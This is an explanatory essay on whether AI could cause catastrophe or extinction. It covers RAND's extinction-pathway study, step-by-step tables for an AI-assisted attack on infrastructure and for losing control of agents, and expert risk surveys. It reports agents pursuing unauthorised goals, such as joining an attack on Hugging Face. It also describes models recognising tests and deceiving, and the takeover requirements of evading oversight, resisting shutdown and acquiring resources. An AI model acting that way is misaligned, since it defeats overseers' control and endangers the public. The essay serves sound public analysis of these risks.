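His other replies are weaker. He observes that the atomic bombs of 1945 killed about a quarter as many people as cars killed worldwide last year, but we can't infer from that how many would die in a war fought with thousands of bombs. He also says that World War II happened without AI. That rebuts the claim that only AI could cause mass death, but most of the people he is arguing with don't believe that.

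Martin Casado, the investor who asked for evidence of marginal risk, made a similar complaint about legislation in 2024, when he accused lawmakers of trying to regulate a mythical future instead of the new risks that AI has introduced.

### What research on fiction can show

A research centre at Cambridge and the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, ran the best-known study of these stories. They held four workshops in 2017 and 2018 with more than 150 scientists, literary scholars, journalists and others. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* describes a strong tendency in English-language stories to give intelligent machines human bodies and to make them either saviours or destroyers. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", already ends with the robots destroying their masters.

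Much of the explanation lies in how stories and news are produced, rather than in computers. Film and television need bodies to show on screen. Stories need conflict, and a world where nothing goes wrong makes a dull one. Studios prefer to fund films that resemble earlier successes. Hurried news editors then choose a familiar picture, which in Britain is often the Terminator, even when the article is about AI safety. In Japanese fiction, intelligent machines are more often friends or tools, such as the cat Doraemon, according to the Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018).

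Some of the fiction isn't about robots. In E.M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops*, humanity depends on and worships a single system that runs everything, and is helpless when the system fails. This scenario requires no villain or weapons, and it is close to Gemini's fourth answer.

*Scary Robots*, a 2019 survey by Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal, asked people in the UK what they believe AI is and how far they accept utopian and dystopian stories about it. A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots. A survey like this can show how people picture AI, but not that they got the idea from a film. The Royal Society acknowledges that its own work reports workshop discussions and isn't a systematic review. It called for studies of news coverage and a large survey of how science fiction influences AI researchers, because that evidence was missing.

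This research supports one of the critics' points, that people would probably imagine killer robots whether or not AI was dangerous. The popularity of the image is therefore not evidence for or against the danger. Many people first learned about asteroid impacts from films, for example, but the impacts are real.

The Royal Society's larger worry was that false fears would crowd out real problems, such as the robustness of digital infrastructure. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, describes the same effect among his colleagues in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025). He writes that doom sounds so much like science fiction that reasonable researchers also dismiss nearer risks that sound nothing like it. He gives the example of mistakes by widely used models, which could do a billion dollars of harm across a few hundred million people. Harm of about three dollars per person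 wouldn't resemble a film plot. It also wouldn't meet the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53, which requires a single incident.

Carlini was once dismissive himself. In 2019 he went to a dinner where OpenAI discussed its model GPT-2, intending to argue that the company's caution was unreasonable. He now says he was right, but for the wrong reason. He had thought worries about such models were silly, but GPT-2 was harmless because it was incompetent.

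In a later essay, *Are large language models worth it?*, Carlini (2025) argues that "that sounds like science fiction" is a poor rebuttal, because today's models would have sounded like science fiction five or ten years ago. This is true, but it helps less than he suggests, since most of what science fiction has described, such as time travel, still hasn't happened. Whether something has appeared in a novel is a bad test of whether it will happen. Carlini mostly disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares, and asks only that people who reject their argument give grounded reasons. He joined Anthropic in 2025, and he warns readers that he would gain financially from the success of language models.

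### Malice, minds and robots

The critics make three claims that need separate answers: that a catastrophe would require a malicious machine, that it would require robots, and that nobody has described the steps that would lead to one.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the most widely reviewed description of the risks. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. In malicious use, people intend the harm, such as criminals who want to break into a bank. The report classes loss of control, the category closest to *The Terminator*, as a malfunction, alongside made-up facts and faulty code. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control,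 with no clear way to regain it.

That definition mentions neither hatred nor consciousness. Carlini puts "wants" in quotation marks when he writes about models, and says that a language model is "math and statistics". He compares it to Stockfish, a chess program that doesn't want to win either. Stockfish still makes moves that bring it closer to winning from any position, and its opponents lose just as they would to a player who wanted to win. A model that consistently acted to bring about some harm would likewise be dangerous whether or not it wanted that harm.

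The claim about robots is partly right. A cyberattack needs no robots, because its targets are computers. In the biological scenarios that worry most experts, a person does the laboratory work. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths that experts discuss: people weaponising AI and people losing control of it. On the first path, people are available to do the physical work.

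Robots matter more when no people are willing to help. In one scenario studied at RAND, an AI controls robots, drones and the systems that run water and power supplies. In another paper, RAND warns that millions of robots might be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, but expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings and says that existing security practices could reduce the danger if people apply them properly. There are not yet nearly enough capable robots to replace human workers in mines, power stations and chip factories, so anyone who proposes that machines could carry on without people has to explain how enough robots would be built.

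### RAND's attempt to write the steps down

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* how he studied the ways AI might cause human extinction. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and all three began as sceptics. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, engineered pathogens and climate change.

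They counted a disaster only if it left fewer than the few thousand survivors they thought were needed to rebuild the population, so a collapse of civilisation alone didn't qualify. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

Even if an AI started a **nuclear war** with all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the team thought some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the cold that followed. The fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

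**Pathogens** came closer. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. To leave only 3,000, it would have to kill all but one person in about 2.7 million. The team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably be designed to kill nearly everyone infected, and that an AI could help spread them quickly around the world. But some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they heard the news, and Vermeer writes that the AI would have to "somehow" reach them.

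Ordinary **climate change** also failed, because survivors could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them would make the whole planet uninhabitable. Vermeer points out that this is less than the mass of plastic people produce in a year, so production on that scale is physically possible. But making 300 megatons over 20 years would mean hiding the production of 15 million tonnes a year, along with the factories, raw materials and deliveries involved.

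The team concluded that an AI would fail unless it had all four of these things:

- an objective of causing extinction
- control over the key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going after the people who maintained it had died

Vermeer calls extinction very hard to bring about, though "not completely out of the realm of possibility". He also thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without intending to.

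Marcus's complaint that nobody has worked through the steps is therefore too sweeping, since a team of sceptics did so in 2025. But their findings give him a good deal of support. The team found physical obstacles on every route, and at one point wrote "somehow" where it had no step to offer.

The study is much less reassuring about catastrophes in general. A nuclear war that killed half of humanity would not count as extinction in Vermeer's test, and neither would a plague that killed one person in a hundred, or about 80 million people. The Sociable, a technology news site, reports that the study found AI could still cause considerable devastation if somebody programmed it to, gave it access to critical systems and let it make the decisions.

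RAND's first requirement is also open to dispute. Vermeer says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, so the AI would have to be trying to cause extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to die as a side effect, because an AI that wanted land and energy for some other purpose would take ours. Carlini describes a version in which AI systems cover the farmland with solar panels and everyone starves. Such an AI wouldn't need to aim at extinction, but it would still need enormous control over the physical world, so the hardest requirements remain even without the first.

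### A cyberattack on infrastructure

A pathway is a sequence of steps from a capability to a harm, each specific enough to check. In the first example, attackers use a language model to shut down a service such as electricity or water. In the table, "observed" means that a language model has done much of that step in a real system.

| Step | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile group gets a capable model and chooses a target | Observed | The GTG-1002 campaign |
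| The model finds a weakness and gets into the target's network | Observed | A handful of GTG-1002's roughly 30 attempts succeeded |
| It reaches the computers that run physical equipment | Tests only | Claude Mythos Preview finished the simulated Cooling Tower attack in 3 of 10 attempts |
| It stops or damages the equipment | Tests only | The same simulation. Stuxnet did this without a language model |
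| It gets past the people defending the network | Tests only, with mixed results | GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion, and AISI's ranges had no active defenders |
| The damage spreads or lasts long enough to be catastrophic | Conjectured | NotPetya cost billions without a language model, but broke no machinery |

The evidence is strongest for the early steps. Bengio and colleagues report that in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the weaknesses present in real software. They also report that criminals and state-linked groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations, but they don't know whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

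Experts who met in January 2026 gave sceptics some support. They broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had so far been incremental rather than transformative, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2026). Criminals and state groups still relied mainly on tricking people into giving up passwords and on publicly known weaknesses, because those methods were still effective and profitable. The experts met before any model had finished one of AISI's simulated attacks, so their view of what AI can do is out of date. Their explanation may still hold, since attackers have little reason to replace methods that work.

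AI can also make the old methods cheaper. Carlini explains that writing an email that convincingly imitates a victim's boss or bank used to take hours or days of research, so attackers found it worthwhile only for valuable targets. A model can do the research for a tiny fraction of the price, which makes everyone else worth deceiving too. Attackers could then start an attack on a power company by deceiving an ordinary clerk.

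The last step is the weakest. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within about six hours, partly by driving to substations and working the switches by hand. If an outage costs an average of $100 per customer per day, six hours without power for that many customers would cost about $5.6 million, and it would take nearly 180 such outages to reach $1 billion. An attack that cut power to 1 million customers for ten days would also reach $1 billion.

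Whether an attack is catastrophic depends a lot on how quickly people can repair the damage. A power company with spare transformers and staff who can run the system by hand might limit an outage to a few hours, but a hospital whose generators fail on the third day might be unable to avoid a disaster. None of this depends on what a language model is or whether it has goals. Very little of it has been tested with AI, because nobody can try such an attack on a working power grid.

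Still, this pathway is unlike a film plot because each of its steps either has happened or has a close precedent. No one has shown that one group could carry out all of them at sufficient scale. Critics who ask for the missing steps can be shown them, and the debate can move on to how good the defences are.

### Losing control of capable agents

The second example has no human attacker. It starts with a company that wants its agents to do useful work.

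| Step | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People give agents long tasks, tools and broad access | Observed | Agents that write software or manage email are ordinary products |
| The agents pursue a goal in a way nobody authorised | Observed | About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face |
| Dangerous abilities go unnoticed because models recognise tests | Partly shown in tests | Models now tell tests from real use more often |
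| The agents keep running where nobody can stop them | Conjectured | OpenAI could still switch its agents off |
| They get money, computers and human help for months | Conjectured | None |
| They control enough physical systems to do mass harm that people can't stop | Conjectured | None |

Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. Bengio, who chaired the work, told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*) that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". By then researchers had seen early signs of models deceiving, cheating and recognising their situation.

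Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans among the abilities that loss of control would require. In September, Axios added that models would need to hide their actions, gain access to real-world systems and resist shutdown, and said they would have to get much better at all of these. But Axios based its reassurance partly on Bengio and colleagues, who used evidence published before December 2025. The attack on Hugging Face came seven months later. The attack doesn't overturn their conclusion, since OpenAI could still stop its agents, but conclusions about "current systems" go out of date quickly.

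The step from misbehaving to escaping is harder than it looks in films. The K2 team's largest model fills 758 gigabytes, so a copy would need about ten specialised 80-gigabyte chips just to hold its weights. It would be too big to hide on a laptop and would have to run in a data centre, where somebody would be billed for the electricity it used. An agent good at breaking into computers might steal access to such machines, as human criminals do, or a person might choose to host it. But it would then have to keep those machines for months while companies and governments looked for it.

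People could also give up control without an AI escaping, as they do in Forster's story. Bengio and colleagues describe automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it. In one experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. The task was labelling data, so the result may not apply to running a power station, where an engineer has more reason to be careful than an annotator does. But if the engineer did stop checking, the system wouldn't have to resist shutdown, because nobody would think of shutting it down.

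A lasting takeover requires the steps in the last three rows, but a billion-dollar loss might not. Mythos 5's malicious software package ran on only 15 systems. If agents in a badly configured test released something that spread as widely as NotPetya, the damage could be done within hours, and switching the agents off that evening would not undo any of it. Someone who finds the takeover story absurd can still worry about this shorter route, because it skips the story's least plausible steps.

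Writing out the steps also shows where people can intervene. A developer can limit what an agent has access to. Researchers can monitor the reasoning that some models write down before they act. Bengio and colleagues list this method among several others, but they describe the wider field of controlling untrustworthy AI as still in its infancy. They say that policymakers have to decide whether to make rules about the access and permissions that AI systems get. The drawback of such rules is that an agent without access to critical equipment can't help run it.

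### Stories with steps but no evidence

Most takeover stories describe steps, but the film-plot objection still succeeds against them. *AI 2027*, the scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes many. In the ending that Carlini quotes, AI covers large areas of land with factories and solar panels, kills nearly everybody with biological weapons in 2030 and sends drones after the survivors. Carlini considers this unlikely but coherent.

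Coherence is a low standard for a prediction, since a good novel is coherent too. A date and a list of weapons make this ending more vivid, but they aren't evidence for it. The ending has nothing comparable to the evidence for a cyberattack. Such evidence could come from a test in which an AI system built a factory or maintained a power supply without people.

Ball and Marcus go further than this when they move from the weakness of extinction stories to the AI problems they consider real. Ball lists fraud, deepfakes and copyright violations. Those are real problems, but he leaves out the wide range of harms between a faked video and human extinction, including an attack on a water supply and a badly run test that costs billions.

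### The winning move that nobody can name

People who fear superintelligence often reply that the demand for steps is unfair. A weak chess player can be sure that he will lose to Stockfish without knowing which move will beat him, because if he could find that move he would be as good as Stockfish. They argue that we likewise can't expect to describe how something much cleverer than us would win, and that our failure to think of a method doesn't make us safe.

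This is true but incomplete. Chess ratings give an exact forecast of a player's expected score without predicting any moves. A player rated D points below the opponent should expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)) of the available points. With a gap of 800, roughly the gap between the best human and the best programs, the formula gives 1/101, or about 1%.

But that forecast is believable because people and programs have played a huge number of games under fixed rules. Nobody has played against a superintelligence, and nobody knows the rules or has a rating for either side. Chess also starts with equal armies. If Stockfish had only its king left, it couldn't beat anyone, because a lone king can't give checkmate. An AI starts with only the access that people have given it, while people start with the power stations, the factories and the police. The chess comparison doesn't show whether a very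 clever player could win from that position.

(The comparison can also mislead in the other direction. A lone king never gets its pieces back, but an AI's developers may keep giving it more tools because it is useful.)

Critics complain that the chess reply makes the claim untestable. If someone answers every request for a missing step with "it would find a way", no gap can count against the claim, and they could use the same reply to defend a prediction that a superintelligence will make us all immortal. The complaint is fair when the reply is the whole argument. Carlini, who takes the danger seriously, admits he doesn't know how to do effective research on this kind of doom.

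The claim becomes partly testable if its supporters predict what should happen before any loss of control. If loss of control is a real prospect, models should get better at evading live security teams, working for weeks without supervision and persuading people to break rules. Researchers can measure all of these abilities. Several years of little progress on them, in models that were otherwise improving, would be good evidence against the pathway, though only the real event could settle whether an AI would win.

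Carlini recommends writing down such commitments in advance as if-then statements. For example, he supports releasing models openly as long as they can't easily help someone produce something as harmful as a nuclear weapon. Sceptics could do the same. Marcus could say which test result would make him worry about a takeover, and Casado could say how large an increase in successful attacks would convince him that the future was no longer mythical.

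## How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Cynthia Rush's remark that "there's a lot of steps" between a language model and a disaster applies most strongly to extinction. A typical extinction scenario depends on five assumptions: companies build a system far more capable than people, the system pursues a goal that conflicts with human survival, it escapes its developers' control, it gets the physical means to kill everyone, and nobody stops it in time.

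If each of the five links has a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the chance that all five hold is 0.5^5, or about 3%. At 20% per link it is about 0.03%, and at 80% it is about 33%. The result depends heavily on the probability given to each link, so a sceptic who argues for a very small result still has to show that particular links are weak.

Yampolskiy and Vemir Ambartsoumean reject the argument in a 2023 survey of scepticism about AI. They argue that AI is already harmful and becomes more dangerous as it grows more sophisticated. That doesn't answer a claim about extinction, because harm from present systems is no evidence that the final steps leading to extinction would happen.

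A better reply is that the links depend on one another. A system capable enough to escape its developers would probably also be good at getting money and resisting shutdown. If the first two links each have a 50% chance of holding, and the chance for each of the other three rises to 80% once those two hold, the total probability is 0.5^2 × 0.8^3, or about 13%.

Uncertainty about the whole problem has a similar effect. Someone might think advanced AI is equally likely to be easy to control, with every link at 20%, or hard to control, with every link at 80%. Each link then has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all five is about 16%, far more than the 3% you get by multiplying five 50% chances. Nearly all of that 16% comes from the hard case, so this person should also see a 50% chance that the danger is tiny.

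There may also be several routes to extinction. Three independent routes with a 3% chance each would give a total risk of 1 - 0.97^3, or about 9%. Real routes would probably share some steps, and if one precaution blocked all three, the total could stay close to 3%.

The estimate also depends on how many steps an author divides the story into. A step with a 50% chance is equivalent to two steps with about a 71% chance each, but people who see two steps tend to give each a middling probability, and two steps at 50% make only 25%. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Soares has argued that the good outcome, not the catastrophe, should be treated as the chain of steps, because it requires many things to go right. Both outcomes can be accurately described as chains, which is a reason to distrust any total that depends on how many steps the author listed.

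### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known attempt to assign reasoned probabilities to such a chain while working for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made public in April 2021, estimates the chance that AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Disempowerment here includes both extinction and survival without any control over the future.

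| Premise, assuming the ones above it | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building AI with advanced skills, planning and strategic awareness becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Avoiding unintended power-seeking is much harder than building systems that merely look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
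| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. The first four premises alone give about 14%, his implied estimate for trillion-dollar damage by this route. By his estimates, a disaster of that size would therefore probably stop short of the worst outcome.

The total is very sensitive to small changes in the premises. Lowering every premise by ten percentage points reduces it to about 1.6%, while raising every premise by ten points, with the last one capped at 100%, increases it to about 13%. Few people could justify choosing 40% over 50% for a premise about the 2060s. Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10% in May 2022, and doubling the third premise to 80% would have been enough to do that.

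He also published reviews by other researchers, whose overall estimates ranged from far below 0.01% to more than 70%. Soares was near the top, and the philosopher David Thorstad was near the bottom. Thorstad thought Carlsmith had given too little support for the claim that capable systems would tend to seek power. The reviewers had read the same report, so their estimates differed mainly because they judged its premises differently. Multiplying probabilities for separate premises made these disagreements easier to locate but didn't resolve them.

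### Whether people would intervene

Several links in the chain depend on what people do, and some sceptics think people would stop the process at one of them. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the checkpoints argument and identify five places to intervene:

- People can decline to build a superintelligence.
- They can keep control of the energy, chips and other resources it needs.
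- They can avoid automating the whole economy.
- They can keep it away from weapons of mass destruction.
- They can switch it off.

In Steven Pinker's version of the argument, the answer to a malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and his co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would have reason to preserve humanity as long as it relied on people for power and hardware. Eric Schmidt suggested in 2016 that humans would notice an AI trying to exterminate them and would turn off the computers.

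Swoboda and colleagues think the last four checkpoints would be of little use because a superintelligence would already exist by then. It could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help, break into weapons systems and keep copies of itself elsewhere. They find the first checkpoint more promising, but using it would require developers to recognise a dangerous system in advance and then cooperate. They are pessimistic about both, because new abilities have appeared in models without warning and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter proposed in 2023.

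Their case against the later checkpoints depends heavily on defining a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually every domain, and so has whatever skill a checkpoint would test. But real systems have improved unevenly. A model that is excellent at breaking into networks but only average at deceiving a security team could still fail at a later checkpoint, and everyone else would learn of the danger from its failure.

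The record of cooperation has also changed a little since they wrote. OpenAI paused part of its training after the attack on Hugging Face. SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development in September 2026 and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, was unimpressed and said the companies exaggerate how much this is a coordination problem, since any of them could stop on its own.

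Governments might intervene instead. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. That order didn't count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released both models.

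The checkpoints may not be independent either, because a single cause, such as fear of losing to a competitor, could make people fail at all five.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the group wrote to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, and 2,052 people, or about 10%, replied. After removing those invited by mistake, the group analysed 1,580 responses.

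The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, and the mean was 18.3% because a minority gave very high estimates. Some respondents may have been thinking mostly of disempowerment, so neither figure is an estimate of extinction alone.

A year earlier, the median had been 5% and the mean 16.2% among the 1,321 people who received that wording, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean rose by only about two points, which is probably a better guide to how much opinion changed than the median, which doubled. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a few different answers can move the median a lot. Across all three versions of the 2024 question, only 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. If two in every hundred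 had answered lower, the median would have fallen below 10%.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, as the largest of its kind. The response rate was 10%, so the results could be biased if worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* that this probably had little effect. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, the organisers paid people to take part, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The best evidence against such bias comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Their median answer was also 5%, so the overall result wasn't due to people with a special interest in the subject.

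Other researchers at the same conferences may still hold different views. Portfolio notes that employees of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to. AI Impacts itself lists the concern that respondents may say 5% when they mean a far smaller probability.

The wording of questions is a bigger problem. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain if both answers were considered forecasts. If experts' answers about their own subject depend this much on phrasing, their answers about extinction deserve at least as much caution.

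Estimates depend even more on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked a similar question of people who chose to attend a discussion of the subject at Harvard. Before the discussion, their mean estimate was 50.5% and their median was in the 40% to 60% band.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. We can't infer from this preference how likely they think a catastrophe is. Someone could favour slowing down at a 1% risk of extinction, while someone else could oppose it at 20% because they expect AI to cure diseases.

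### Estimates from individuals

News reports quote individuals more often than surveys. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within the next decade. The summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", which ends more than five years sooner. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate", according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He also said that nobody knows how to estimate the probability.

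Other figures from the same autumn are higher. Irving compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put it at one in three within ten years, but added, "It depends on what we do next" (NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years*). Neel Nanda of DeepMind said it was at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

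Irving's and Nanda's figures come from interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, which admits that its sample isn't representative. SMARTmania reports that Palisade approached people through its own contacts, and that those with something to say were more likely to accept. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Yampolskiy), and warns that people define "doom" differently. An average of these estimates would mostly reflect whose estimates were included.

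Many sceptics decline to give a number. *AI could possibly end humanity* (Broad and Metz, 2026) reports that Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, would worry much more about a virus escaping from a laboratory and killing millions than about an AI doing so. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) is more concerned about people using AI to oppress and kill others. He could therefore give extinction a probability close to zero and a catastrophe a high one.

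Ball questions whether people who build AI are the right experts. He quotes Emily Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed" in the news, where industry insiders are too readily believed and critics are put in a "sceptics box". The chain of links partly supports this complaint, because someone who trains models can judge how capable they will become but has no special knowledge of the later links, such as epidemics, power grids or how armies respond to an attack. Most of the obstacles RAND's team found were in those links. The complaint also applies to confident sceptics, since expertise in language doesn't extend to epidemics either.

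### Forecasters against AI experts

Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, says nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, but rates FRI's surveys the best of the known attempts to answer the question. FRI compares subject experts with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various threats made estimates, exchanged arguments and earned money for persuading one another. The two groups' estimates hardly converged over months of argument. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and about 2%.

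AI experts and superforecasters each have a reason to discount the other group's estimates. AI experts understand the technology better, but people who already fear it may be more likely to enter the field. Superforecasters have better forecasting records, but they earned them on questions that had answers within months or a few years, such as who would win an election.

FRI then tried to find out why they disagreed. It brought together 22 people, half of them concerned about AI and half sceptical, and gave them weeks to discuss it. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other.

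The participants also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI could copy itself, obtain resources and avoid shutdown. FRI expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. This is discouraging for the if-then commitments that Carlini recommends, because even people who wanted a decisive test struggled to find one.

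Much of the disagreement was about timing. When asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, including extinction, a large fall in population and very low well-being, the sceptics gave a probability of 30% and the concerned group 40%. The sceptics generally expected the world to change more slowly, leaving more time to adapt.

### Estimates of smaller catastrophes

Superforecasters, people who are good at forecasting, had been more doubtful than experts about extinction, but they gave higher odds of a smaller disaster than experts did. In FRI's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%.

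FRI's threshold for deaths is low enough that a plane crash caused by an AI system's error could reach it. Some forecasters had transport accidents in mind, although more expected failures of critical infrastructure or cyberattacks. The threshold for damage is $100 billion, compared with $1 billion in California's SB 53. NotPetya caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, so it would have met California's threshold but not FRI's.

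Members of the public gave the same event a 35% chance. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that people fear new risks and tolerate familiar ones. This tendency may explain some of the alarm about AI, but in this survey the public was considerably less worried than the experts.

FRI also asked about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, over 800 million people, within five years. The experts answered separately for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

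| AI-related catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are median estimates, and they depend much more on the speed of AI progress than on any other factor FRI reported. The experts attributed about two-thirds of all the risk of a catastrophe on this scale to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. Some forecasters who expected serious harm still gave low numbers because they thought smaller disasters would lead governments to act before anything killed 800 million people.

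### How much weight the numbers can bear

Estimates of extinction risk can't be checked the way weather forecasts can. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about ten of them, and if it rains on forty, the forecasts were bad. Human extinction has no past cases to count, and no one would be alive to score the forecasts if it happened. The extra digit in a figure such as 0.38% comes from taking the median of many guesses, so it doesn't make the figure more exact than 10%.

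Forecasts of what AI will learn to do can be checked against results, and they have been poor. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. The expected date for machines that can do every task moved from 2061 in AI Impacts' 2016 survey to 2042 in its 2024 survey.

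These errors are a reason to take FRI's column for rapid progress seriously, but they don't show that everyone has underestimated the danger by the same amount. Predicting a mathematics score is different from predicting what people do after a disaster, and in the tournament FRI found no clear relation between accuracy on short-term questions and concern about extinction. The experts' 8.6% forecast for the Olympiad was closer, but it was also bad.

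The forecasts still disprove the claim that nobody who understands AI worries about it, which is one reason AI Impacts collects them. Katja Grace, who leads its surveys, sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates. Rough estimates can support decisions that would be the same across the whole range. For example, requiring safety tests before release may be sensible whether the risk is 0.38% or 3%. A worldwide halt to AI development would be far more expensive, and someone who put the risk at 0.38% could reasonably oppose it while someone who put it at 20% demanded it.

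The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, takes no position on the probability. He joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety partly because he doesn't know how worried he should be. He calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. His arithmetic is correct, but nobody could measure so small a change in a probability that experts place anywhere from near zero to near certainty. The calculation is a good reason to study the problem, but it isn't evidence that any particular project would make people safer.
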